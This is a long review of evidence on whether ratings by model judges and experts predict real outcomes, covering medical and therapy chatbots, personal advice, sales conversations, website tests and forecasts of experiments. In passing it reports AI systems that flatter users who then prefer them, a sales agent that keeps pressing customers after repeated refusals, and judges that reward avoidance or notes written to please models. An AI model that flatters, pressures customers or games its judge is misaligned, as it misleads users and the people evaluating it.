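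## Do ratings of medical and personal advice predict who ends up better off?

Doctors can often agree that a piece of medical advice is correct, but the advice helps only if the patient describes the right symptoms, understands the answer and acts on it. Many minor illnesses also clear up regardless of the advice. Personal advice seldom has an agreed right answer, so a rating may mostly reflect how the conversation felt.

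### Correct models and confused users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios. One described a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

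When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

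The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Much of the first drop came from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that participants began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to seek emergency care.

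The second drop happened because people could not tell which suggestions were right. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

A judge that grades answers to complete scenarios would not detect either drop. One that reads the conversations could penalise a model for failing to ask about other symptoms, but it would still have no record of what the person concluded.

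Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people did using the models. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question supplies the important facts, but a patient may not know which facts matter. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji describes diagnosing from incomplete and disorganised information as a core clinical skill.

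Simulated patients also failed to predict how real people did. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient and consult the same three assistants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their choices also varied much less, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none. Across scenarios, their rate of choosing the right action was only weakly associated with real people's rate, and their rate of naming a relevant condition had no relationship to real people's.

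The study collected its data between August and October 2024, and much better models have since replaced the three it tested. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results for users. The participants also only imagined having the symptoms, and someone frightened by a real headache might describe it more or less carefully than they did. Finally, the study measured whether participants chose the right action in a scenario, which is a decision rather than a health outcome.

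### Better clinical decisions and patients' recovery

Two studies in Kenya followed real patients. At Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. The officer gets a green tick if the tool finds no concerns, a yellow alert for moderate concerns, or a red alert that they have to acknowledge before continuing.

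In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Two model judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, rated records using the same instructions. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors, according to each kind of rater.

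| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

By the usual standard of agreement with human raters, these models are good judges. GPT-4.1's rating of the patient history was within one point of a physician's in 87.0% of cases, compared with 77.8% for two physicians. On whether the history contained any error, the kappa with physicians was 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.31 for o3, compared with 0.26 between physicians. All three kappas are low, even though the physicians had received training and example ratings.

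Patients' recovery did not clearly improve. Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups also had almost the same rates of unplanned return visits and visits to other clinics.

The study was too small to detect a plausible benefit, so this result does not show that the ratings were wrong. Detecting a true fall from 4.3% to 3.8% with 80% probability would take about 24,000 answered calls per group, and Penda had fewer than 8,000. The tool prevented a treatment error in about 7% of visits. If each such error made a patient five percentage points more likely to still feel unwell, preventing them would reduce the share of unwell patients by only about a third of a percentage point. Even if the physicians were right about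 every error, the phone calls would probably still show no clear difference.

The larger improvements in the model judges' ratings are harder to interpret. AI Consult is itself a language model, and it prompts clinicians to document more. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote notes of 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may have taught clinicians to write notes that language models rate highly. The model judges may instead have detected real improvements that the physicians missed. The recovery data are too imprecise to settle the question.

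The alerts are also ratings by a model judge, and they matched the physicians' opinions fairly well. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. But for ordering tests, the alert's color was unrelated to the physicians' ratings.

A later trial tested almost the same tool with a stricter measure of patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as determined by experts. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as one of the first randomised trials to test whether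 generative AI improves patients' outcomes and not just clinicians' performance.

| | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating: appropriate diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Experts' rating: appropriate treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patients' rating: high satisfaction | – | – | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |
| Outcome: treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

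The unadjusted treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between clinics and officers, was below 1, which suggests a benefit. The two results can differ because the groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. The adjusted result corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would be a quarter of all failures, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

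As in Bean and colleagues' experiment, much of the good advice did not reach the patient. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert messages to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some of the benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual heart sound in an infant and credits AI Consult with stopping her from sending the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. An untreated defect might cause no problems within 14 days but serious ones later. However, the officer can't know what she would have done without the tool, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong about how AI had affected their own work.

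### Patient satisfaction

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) is the best-known evidence that patients' ratings can be a poor guide to who ends up better off. It used survey data from 51,946 American adults and tracked deaths over an average of about four years. The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, after adjustments for health and other characteristics, and spent about 9% more on health care and prescription drugs.

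Doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs the patients don't need. But seriously ill people may see their doctors more often and come to value them, and a survey can't measure illness well enough to rule this out. The study did not randomly assign anyone to a more pleasing doctor, so it can't show that satisfaction, or the care that produces it, caused the deaths.

However, *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better patient experience generally went with safer and more effective care. Glickman and colleagues (2010) found that American hospitals with more satisfied heart attack patients followed treatment guidelines more closely and had fewer deaths among those patients.

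The studies may conflict partly because some compare hospitals, while Fenton and colleagues compared individual people. A hospital's average rating covers many patients, so differences in temperament and illness partly cancel out, and what remains may reflect how well the hospital is run. Individual ratings depend much more on those differences. Answers to questions about experience, such as whether a doctor explained how to take a medicine, are also closer to facts than ratings of overall satisfaction are. A judge trained on patients' ratings might therefore learn something useful from averages or specific questions, and much less from one patient's overall score.

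Patients' reactions can be misleading. In the first Penda study, patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the physicians thought some of their medicine was inappropriate (7.9%) than if all of it was appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt their need for medicine had been met. Seeking care elsewhere is a downstream outcome, but a judge trained to reduce it could learn to favour unnecessary antibiotics.

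### Personal advice, companionship and flattery

Several trials have compared people's opinions of AI conversations with what happened afterwards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers contacted participants again two to three weeks later.

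In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 people talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity so that some versions were warm and tried to form a relationship, while others were cold and formal.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most discussed personal topics every other day with an AI that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide about a charitable donation after discussing it with a chatbot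 or another person, or without advice.

| Study | Comparison | What users reported about the AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | 76% followed its advice, compared with 60% | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold AI | The warm AI was 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable (out of 100) | No detectable difference in emotional or social health |
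| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering or neutral AI | The flattering AI was more understanding and helpful | Lower satisfaction with real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7) |
| Maier and colleagues | AI or human adviser | The AI was more rational, trustworthy and convincing | No difference in donations |

Apart from the donations, these outcomes are self-reported. But they describe people's lives rather than the quality of the AI's replies, so they can differ from ratings of the AI, as they did here.

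A company could easily mistake people following advice for success. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. Yet the advice did no more for long-term well-being than a chat about hobbies, and it slightly lowered well-being immediately after the conversation. People whose AI had access to their personal details followed its advice a little more often and reported higher well-being than those whose AI did not. In the hobby group, 60% also said they had followed the advice they got, which shows that people readily say this whatever they discussed.

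Luettgau and colleagues checked the safety of the replies in that trial with a small model they had trained on ratings by licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. This judge chose the right level on a five-level scale 70% of the time. With the middle level left out, it separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy. The researchers blocked the replies it flagged and later judged only 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. The judge may well have been right about safety, but safe advice does not necessarily help the person who receives it.

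The null result from Kirk and colleagues is more precise than the Kenyan results. For emotional health, the 95% interval for the difference between warm and cold AI runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit is probably very small. The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 relative to the cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. People also became more attached to the warm versions and felt sadder when conversations ended.

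First impressions were the least reliable. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only four points more by the twentieth. Developers usually train reward models on preferences from single conversations, so they would collect those preferences when warmth is most appealing. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, also found that users' views of an AI's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether the AI had personal information about them.

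Some of the ratings were consistent with the outcomes. Users found the warm versions more likeable but not more helpful, which fits the lack of any lasting benefit. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics with the AI. The personal group liked the AI slightly more but rated it four points less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse after four weeks. A judge trained on helpfulness ratings would therefore have correctly ranked the politics condition higher, unlike one trained on likeability.

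But asking about helpfulness is not a reliable solution. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, users rated conversations with the flattering AI as more helpful. People can apparently tell comfort from information when asked about each separately. In a separate experiment, 391 people felt more cared for and validated by the flattering AI but did not rate its practical advice and new perspectives significantly higher.

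The drop in social satisfaction was small, and people did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to how understood people felt by the AI compared with other people. Those with the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by an average of 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for those with the flattering AI. This kind of analysis can't prove that the narrower gap caused the drop, but the random assignment does show that the type of AI made a difference.

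When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favor flattery, a problem that also led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

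Expert ratings of advice may not predict who ends up better off. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared popular advice from Reddit with advice from language models and ranked the models' advice higher for both effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Nobody in the comparison acted on the advice, so the experts could only rate how effective it looked.

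### Therapists' ratings and therapy judges

Trained observers have long rated psychotherapy sessions for adherence (how closely the therapist follows the treatment method) and competence (how skilfully the therapist does so). *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined 36 studies comparing these ratings with patients' outcomes. The average correlation with outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero.

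Technique could still help patients despite these weak correlations. Most of the therapists had training and supervision, so their ratings may have varied too little to reveal a relationship. Therapists may also work harder at technique with patients who aren't improving, which would hide a real benefit. A chatbot that ignores the method entirely could do worse than any therapist in these studies. But the results give little reason to assume that higher-rated sessions help patients more.

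*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that imitates this kind of rating. The judge, TherapyJudge, is a prompted language model that reads a ten-message session and scores it on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which covers 11 skills such as setting an agenda, collaborating with the patient and assigning homework. It also flags four safety problems, such as failing to respond to a crisis. Two licensed practitioners rated 116 sessions between AI therapists and simulated patients, and the judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with their ratings.

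The judge's correlation of 0.56 with the experts is respectable for this scale, since an early study of human raters found a reliability of only 0.59. Agreement between the two practitioners varied widely, with rank correlations from 0.35 for the use of specific techniques to 0.79 for collaboration. But if expert ratings of competence correlate 0.07 with recovery, and the judge's departures from the experts are unrelated to recovery, the judge's scores would correlate only about 0.04 with recovery (0.56 × 0.07).

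Huang and colleagues also tested the judge on 133 counselling sessions led by human clinicians, and it clearly separated sessions labelled high-quality from those labelled low-quality. This shows the judge works outside simulations, but the labels describe session quality, not what happened to the clients.

The researchers then used the judge's scores to train a small AI therapist. The therapist's average skill score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.16 to 0.59 according to the judge and from 0.15 to 0.57 according to human experts. The close match suggests that the therapist did not simply learn to exploit errors that only the judge makes. It could still have learned something that both the judge and the experts wrongly believe helps patients, and tests on simulated patients can't reveal such a mistake.

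A model judge can also score an AI counsellor highly for avoiding the difficult part of therapy. Real clients often change the subject, withdraw or reject a suggestion, but simulated clients tend to start cooperating after a few messages, as simulated students do in tutoring benchmarks. For *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built simulated clients that resist when a counsellor touches on a painful belief. They tested 19 AI counsellors and had DeepSeek-v3.2 judge the conversations.

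General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 scored highest on most measures. When clients resisted, these models mainly offered general psychological information or asked harmless questions, and the clients cooperated in over 70% of their turns. Specialised counselling models provoked more arguments and denial, and their scores fell further. Qin and colleagues conclude that the judge gave higher scores for fluency and avoidance than for dealing with resistance.

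Their interpretation is plausible, but they were also promoting their own counselling model, which uses strategies such as confrontation. Backing off can be sensible if pushing would make a client leave. The study had no real clients, so it can't show which approach works better. The same model also played the clients and judged the replies, so its idea of a good reply may have influenced both the clients' behaviour and the judgments.

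HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations, contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians (Arora et al., 2025). GPT-4.1 decides whether a model's reply meets each criterion, and the researchers validated its decisions against those of physicians. Some criteria reward asking for missing information, which was one of the problems in Bean and colleagues' experiment. But the benchmark covers only the next reply, and the person in the conversation never acts on it. OpenAI reports that HealthBench scores doubled between GPT-4o and o3, and acknowledges a gap between what models can do and how people use them in practice.

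None of these validations used patients' outcomes. HealthBench's grader and TherapyJudge were compared with clinicians' opinions, and Qin and colleagues' judge was compared with behaviour in simulated conversations. The first Penda study comes closest because it reports both GPT-4.1's ratings and patients' recovery for the same clinics. But it compares the two groups of clinicians, and a single comparison between groups can't show whether visits with better ratings led to better recoveries.

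Penda's records could support a more direct test. About 15,000 patients answered the follow-up calls, and a model judge can rate the notes from all their visits. An analyst could check whether patients recovered more often after visits with higher scores, then do the same for the visits that physicians rated. The analysis would have to account for the severity of the illness, because complicated cases are harder to treat well and slower to improve. For therapy, researchers could apply TherapyJudge to conversations from a trial that tracked symptoms. Huang and colleagues cite one in which the chatbot Therabot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. If the judge's scores for early sessions predicted which patients improved later, that would be better evidence than its agreement with experts.

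## How well do models predict sales and experimental results?

Businesses record who paid and run randomised tests of their products, so there are plenty of outcomes to compare with a judge's scores. Two studies from 2026, one of sales conversations and one of web pages, each found at most a weak relationship between a model's overall verdict and what customers did. Models have done much better when asked to forecast an experiment's result from a detailed description of it.

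### Sales conversations on a matchmaking platform

Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a Chinese platform that charges parents 469 yuan a month, or 1,688 yuan a year, for help finding a partner for an adult son or daughter. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored conversations between parents and the platform's human sales staff from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. The researchers then compared the scores with payment records for 60 conversations, 25 of which had led to a payment.

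| What the judge scored | Rank correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (when to press on and when to wait) | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Memory of the conversation so far | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the first two dimensions remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven at once. In the total, needs, empathy and pacing each had a weight of 20%, and the other dimensions had weights of 5% to 15%. With equal weights for all seven, the total's correlation with payment dropped to 0.23.

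A total can predict worse than its best part because irrelevant scores add variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose that $k$ scores, all on the same scale, have correlations $r_j$ with the outcome and an average correlation of $q$ with one another. Their sum then correlates with the outcome at

$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum_j r_j}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)q}}$$

An irrelevant score adds nothing to the top of the fraction but still increases the bottom. For example, if two uncorrelated scores each correlate 0.36 with payment, their sum correlates 0.72 / √2 = 0.51 with payment. Adding five irrelevant scores, uncorrelated with these and with each other, reduces this to 0.72 / √7 = 0.27, even though the judge measures the two useful things as accurately as before.

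On the matchmaking platform, overlap between the scores seems to have weakened the total's correlation with payment, as did the inclusion of irrelevant scores. The seven correlations in the table add up to 1.36, so if the scores had been unrelated to one another, an equally weighted total would have correlated about 0.51 with payment. The actual correlation was 0.23, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.66 between the scores, although the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Like the models that rated maths lessons, the judge apparently gave each conversation similar marks for everything, so the total mostly reflected one general impression.

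This would also explain why, oddly, a higher memory score predicted fewer sales when Chen, Liu and colleagues put needs, pacing and memory into one statistical model. If the memory score contains little except the general impression, subtracting it from the needs and pacing scores leaves what is specific to them. But with only 25 sales, the estimate is very imprecise.

The researchers also tried weights they had chosen using an earlier pilot, which raised pacing to 40% and dropped memory. With these weights, the total's correlation was 0.35, about the same as for pacing alone. They also fitted weights on three quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The correlation averaged 0.29, compared with 0.18 for equal weights, but each test used only 15 conversations and the results varied widely. The gap between the original total and the best single dimension could also be due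 to chance.

Good pacing may not have caused the sales. The association became slightly stronger after an adjustment for conversation length, so length doesn't explain it. But a customer who already wants to buy makes any seller's timing look good. The judge also read whole conversations, and the later messages may have revealed who was about to pay. The conversations that led to payment came from a set the platform called "golden", and if the platform chose them partly as examples of good selling, the scores would look more predictive than they are.

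Half of the golden conversations also showed trust problems after the purchase, and customers often mentioned refunds, so customers who paid were not always satisfied.

### A false paradox in the pilot

Among the pilot's 14 conversations, those that ended without a sale had scored better on average (2.70) than those that ended in a sale (2.48).

But the apparent paradox in the pilot came mainly from comparing two kinds of seller. An AI agent held ten of the conversations and human staff held four. Humans made all three sales, partly because the researchers had selected human conversations that tended to be successful. The judge gave the AI higher marks for memory (3.7 compared with 2.6) and for finding out what customers needed (3.0 compared with 2.4), which raised the average score for conversations that didn't end in a sale. Among human sellers in the later study, higher scores went with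 more sales.

The AI was weaker at pacing, scoring 1.6 compared with 2.4 for the humans. In six of the ten AI conversations, the AI kept pushing after the customer had rejected the offer at least three times. This problem did not show up in single replies. When Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the AI's next reply with the human's at 50 points in human-led conversations, the AI won 19 times, lost 19 and tied 12. A judge that grades one reply at a time, as HealthBench's grader does, would probably have rated the two sellers equally.

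### Picking the winner of a website test

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page and counts how many buy or sign up. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested whether a model could pick the winner from screenshots. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells a tool that makes such predictions. The company was evaluating its own product, but it published mostly negative results.

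The 330 tests came from the case library of an agency that redesigns websites to increase sales. Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked a winner 16 to 20 times for each test, with the two pages shown in both orders, and the majority choice counted as its prediction. The kappa between its predictions and the recorded winners, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.14 (interval 0.03 to 0.25). The new version had won 76% of the tests in the library, so always picking it would have been right about three times in four, but with a kappa of 0.

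Many of the recorded winners were doubtful. Dooskin recalculated the statistics and found that only 152 of the 336 results were significant. Another 148 were not, and 36 lacked the figures needed for the calculation. On the significant tests, the judge's kappa was 0.11, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.26.

If the judge were predicting customers' behaviour, it should do worse on the inconclusive tests, because chance has more influence on which version finishes ahead. Yet it agreed with the labels on inconclusive tests slightly more often than with those on reliable tests. Dooskin's explanation is that the agency and the model share a prior. The agency's calls on marginal tests may reflect the profession's beliefs about what ought to work, which the model also learned from its training data. For instance, the agency may have been more willing to publish an inconclusive result when the page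 it expected to win came out ahead, and the judge would tend to pick the same page.

This evidence is weak by itself, since the two kappas are close and their intervals overlap. The agreement among judges is more persuasive.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with two different prompts | 0.88 |
| Each of these judges and the recorded winners | 0.18 to 0.21 |
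| Pairs of human experts | 0.53 |
| Human experts and the recorded winners | −0.03 |

The human experts were 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests who had not studied the agency's library. Each predicted the results of 50 tests with significant results, and the old version had won half of them. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and were no more accurate when they felt confident. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. The interval for their kappa runs from −0.24 to 0.17, so they may have had slight skill, but a model judge could have matched their opinions closely and still done no better than chance. Dooskin also cites a survey by Ron Kohavi, an expert on online experiments, in which more than 200 practitioners predicted eight real tests and averaged 2.3 correct answers.

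A standard formula shows how little a large panel adds when its members think alike. If votes on the same test have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. For the experts, $\rho$ was 0.54, so 15 of them were worth 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) = 1.8 independent experts. Sixteen votes from a model were worth between 1.9 and 2.6. Highly correlated votes would be no problem if the voters agreed because they were right, but these experts agreed with one another while scoring at chance.

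### A judge that abstains when unsure

Squoosh's product makes a prediction only when the model's votes are lopsided. The margin is the difference between the two sides' votes divided by the total, so a split of 16 to 4 gives (16 − 4) / 20 = 0.6. With a minimum margin of 0.6, the judge made a prediction on 49% of the tests. For the tests in this group with significant results, its kappa was 0.31, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.56. This kappa is probably too high, because Dooskin examined four thresholds and highlights the one with the best result.

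The company also tested a stricter rule that required a unanimous vote. It had set this rule before it found the result for the 0.6 margin, and applied it to 109 tests that it had not used to calibrate the judge. The judge made a call on 33 of them, with a kappa of −0.10 (interval −0.20 to 0). It was right on 76% of the 33, while always choosing the new version would have been right on 94%, because the new version had won 31. The judge was wrong all six times it chose the old version, and it missed both tests that the old version had won.

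Dooskin reasonably calls this result inconclusive. By the company's calculation, a proper confirmation would need about 140 unanimous calls, and because the old version had only two wins, kappa depends heavily on a couple of tests. Squoosh has registered a plan for a larger test with a partner's data, but for now the only evidence for the confidence rule comes from the same tests that suggested it.

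On 31 tests, the votes were also unanimous in an earlier run, and the two runs agreed every time. But such consistency can come from a fixed belief, which may be wrong. In one test, all 36 votes across two runs favoured an interactive sign-up process that drew visitors in gradually, but the plain sign-up page won.

### Forecasting social and economic experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects of interventions in 70 American survey experiments. GPT-4 played people from a representative sample, read what each experimental group had read and answered the survey questions. The predicted effect was the difference between the groups' average simulated answers. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

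The published version of the study, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The models' predictions put the effects in roughly the right order but made them too large, about twice the real size according to Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology. He also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. In a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once), the predictions correlated less strongly with the real effects, but still about as well as pooled expert forecasts.

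Several earlier studies had also found that models could predict experimental results:

- Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results and those of 119 experts 0.87, while GPT-3.5 managed only 0.07.
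- In BrainBench, a test of predicting neuroscience results, models were right 81% of the time and human neuroscientists 63%, as Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports. A model specialised in neuroscience reached 86%. The Decoder's *llms can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* adds that 171 neuroscientists took part, with ten years' experience on average.
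- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. The predictions were less reliable for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

A published experiment may be in a model's training data, so the model may be reproducing the result rather than predicting it. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain all of its success. The 78% for field experiments is harder to interpret because those experiments came from published papers.

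*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence with current models. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked for numerical forecasts of the effects. A typical question was how many percentage points a pricing scheme would add to the share of visitors who bought something. She compared the forecasts with results that first became public after each model's cutoff date.

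OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result, which is less than one mark on an exam where pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 15. Many real effects are small, so even a forecast of no effect is often close. Vivalt therefore compared the model's squared errors, which give large misses extra weight, with those of two simple rules.

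| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| No effect | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column uses the 19 papers for which Vivalt could estimate how much the results would vary by chance, and it removes that variation because nobody can forecast it. After this adjustment, the model's error was less than half that of the better simple rule.

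The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked them for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and the models' errors were larger where their ranges were wider. Squoosh's confidence rule has not been comparably confirmed on new data.

To guard against leaked results, Vivalt searched for earlier talks, abstracts and press reports, and asked the models to flag any result they recognised. They flagged none from the papers she kept, but did recognise some of the papers she had excluded. The models still beat the average-effect rule when she removed up to about half of the sample, starting with the papers they had forecast best.

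The sample favours experiments with good descriptions. Only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions that could be written from the plans had a result that matched closely enough to use. The study also has no human forecasts of the same experiments, so it can't show whether economists would have done as well.

### Machine learning experiments and research ideas

The same test is quicker in AI research, because a computer can run the experiment within hours. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photos. Five models then received the existing program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The researchers ran the changed programs and could compare 269 of the resulting scores with the predictions.

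| Model | Variance explained (R²) | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. If predictions and results follow normal distributions, someone who picks the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest can expect about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. That would save a lot of computing time. But accuracy varied greatly by task, with GPT-6 Astra's R² ranging from 0.02 to 0.81.

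Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. For Opus 5.5, a real change of 2 units went with a predicted change of only about 1.2. This alone is little cause for concern, because any sensible forecaster with incomplete information makes predictions that are less extreme than the outcomes. Someone choosing an idea needs to know how large the real change is, on average, for a given prediction, which is R² divided by the reported slope. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.8, so a predicted gain of 1 unit meant a real gain of about 0.8. For the other models, the real gain was between 0.6 and 0.7. In this sense, the predictions were too optimistic about the ideas that looked best.

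The study's design probably made it easier to predict whether an idea would improve or worsen the score than it would be in practice. The researchers asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that good and bad results would both be common. A company choosing among changes that its engineers all expect to help faces a harder task. The models did not favour their own ideas, although other researchers have found this bias in model judges.

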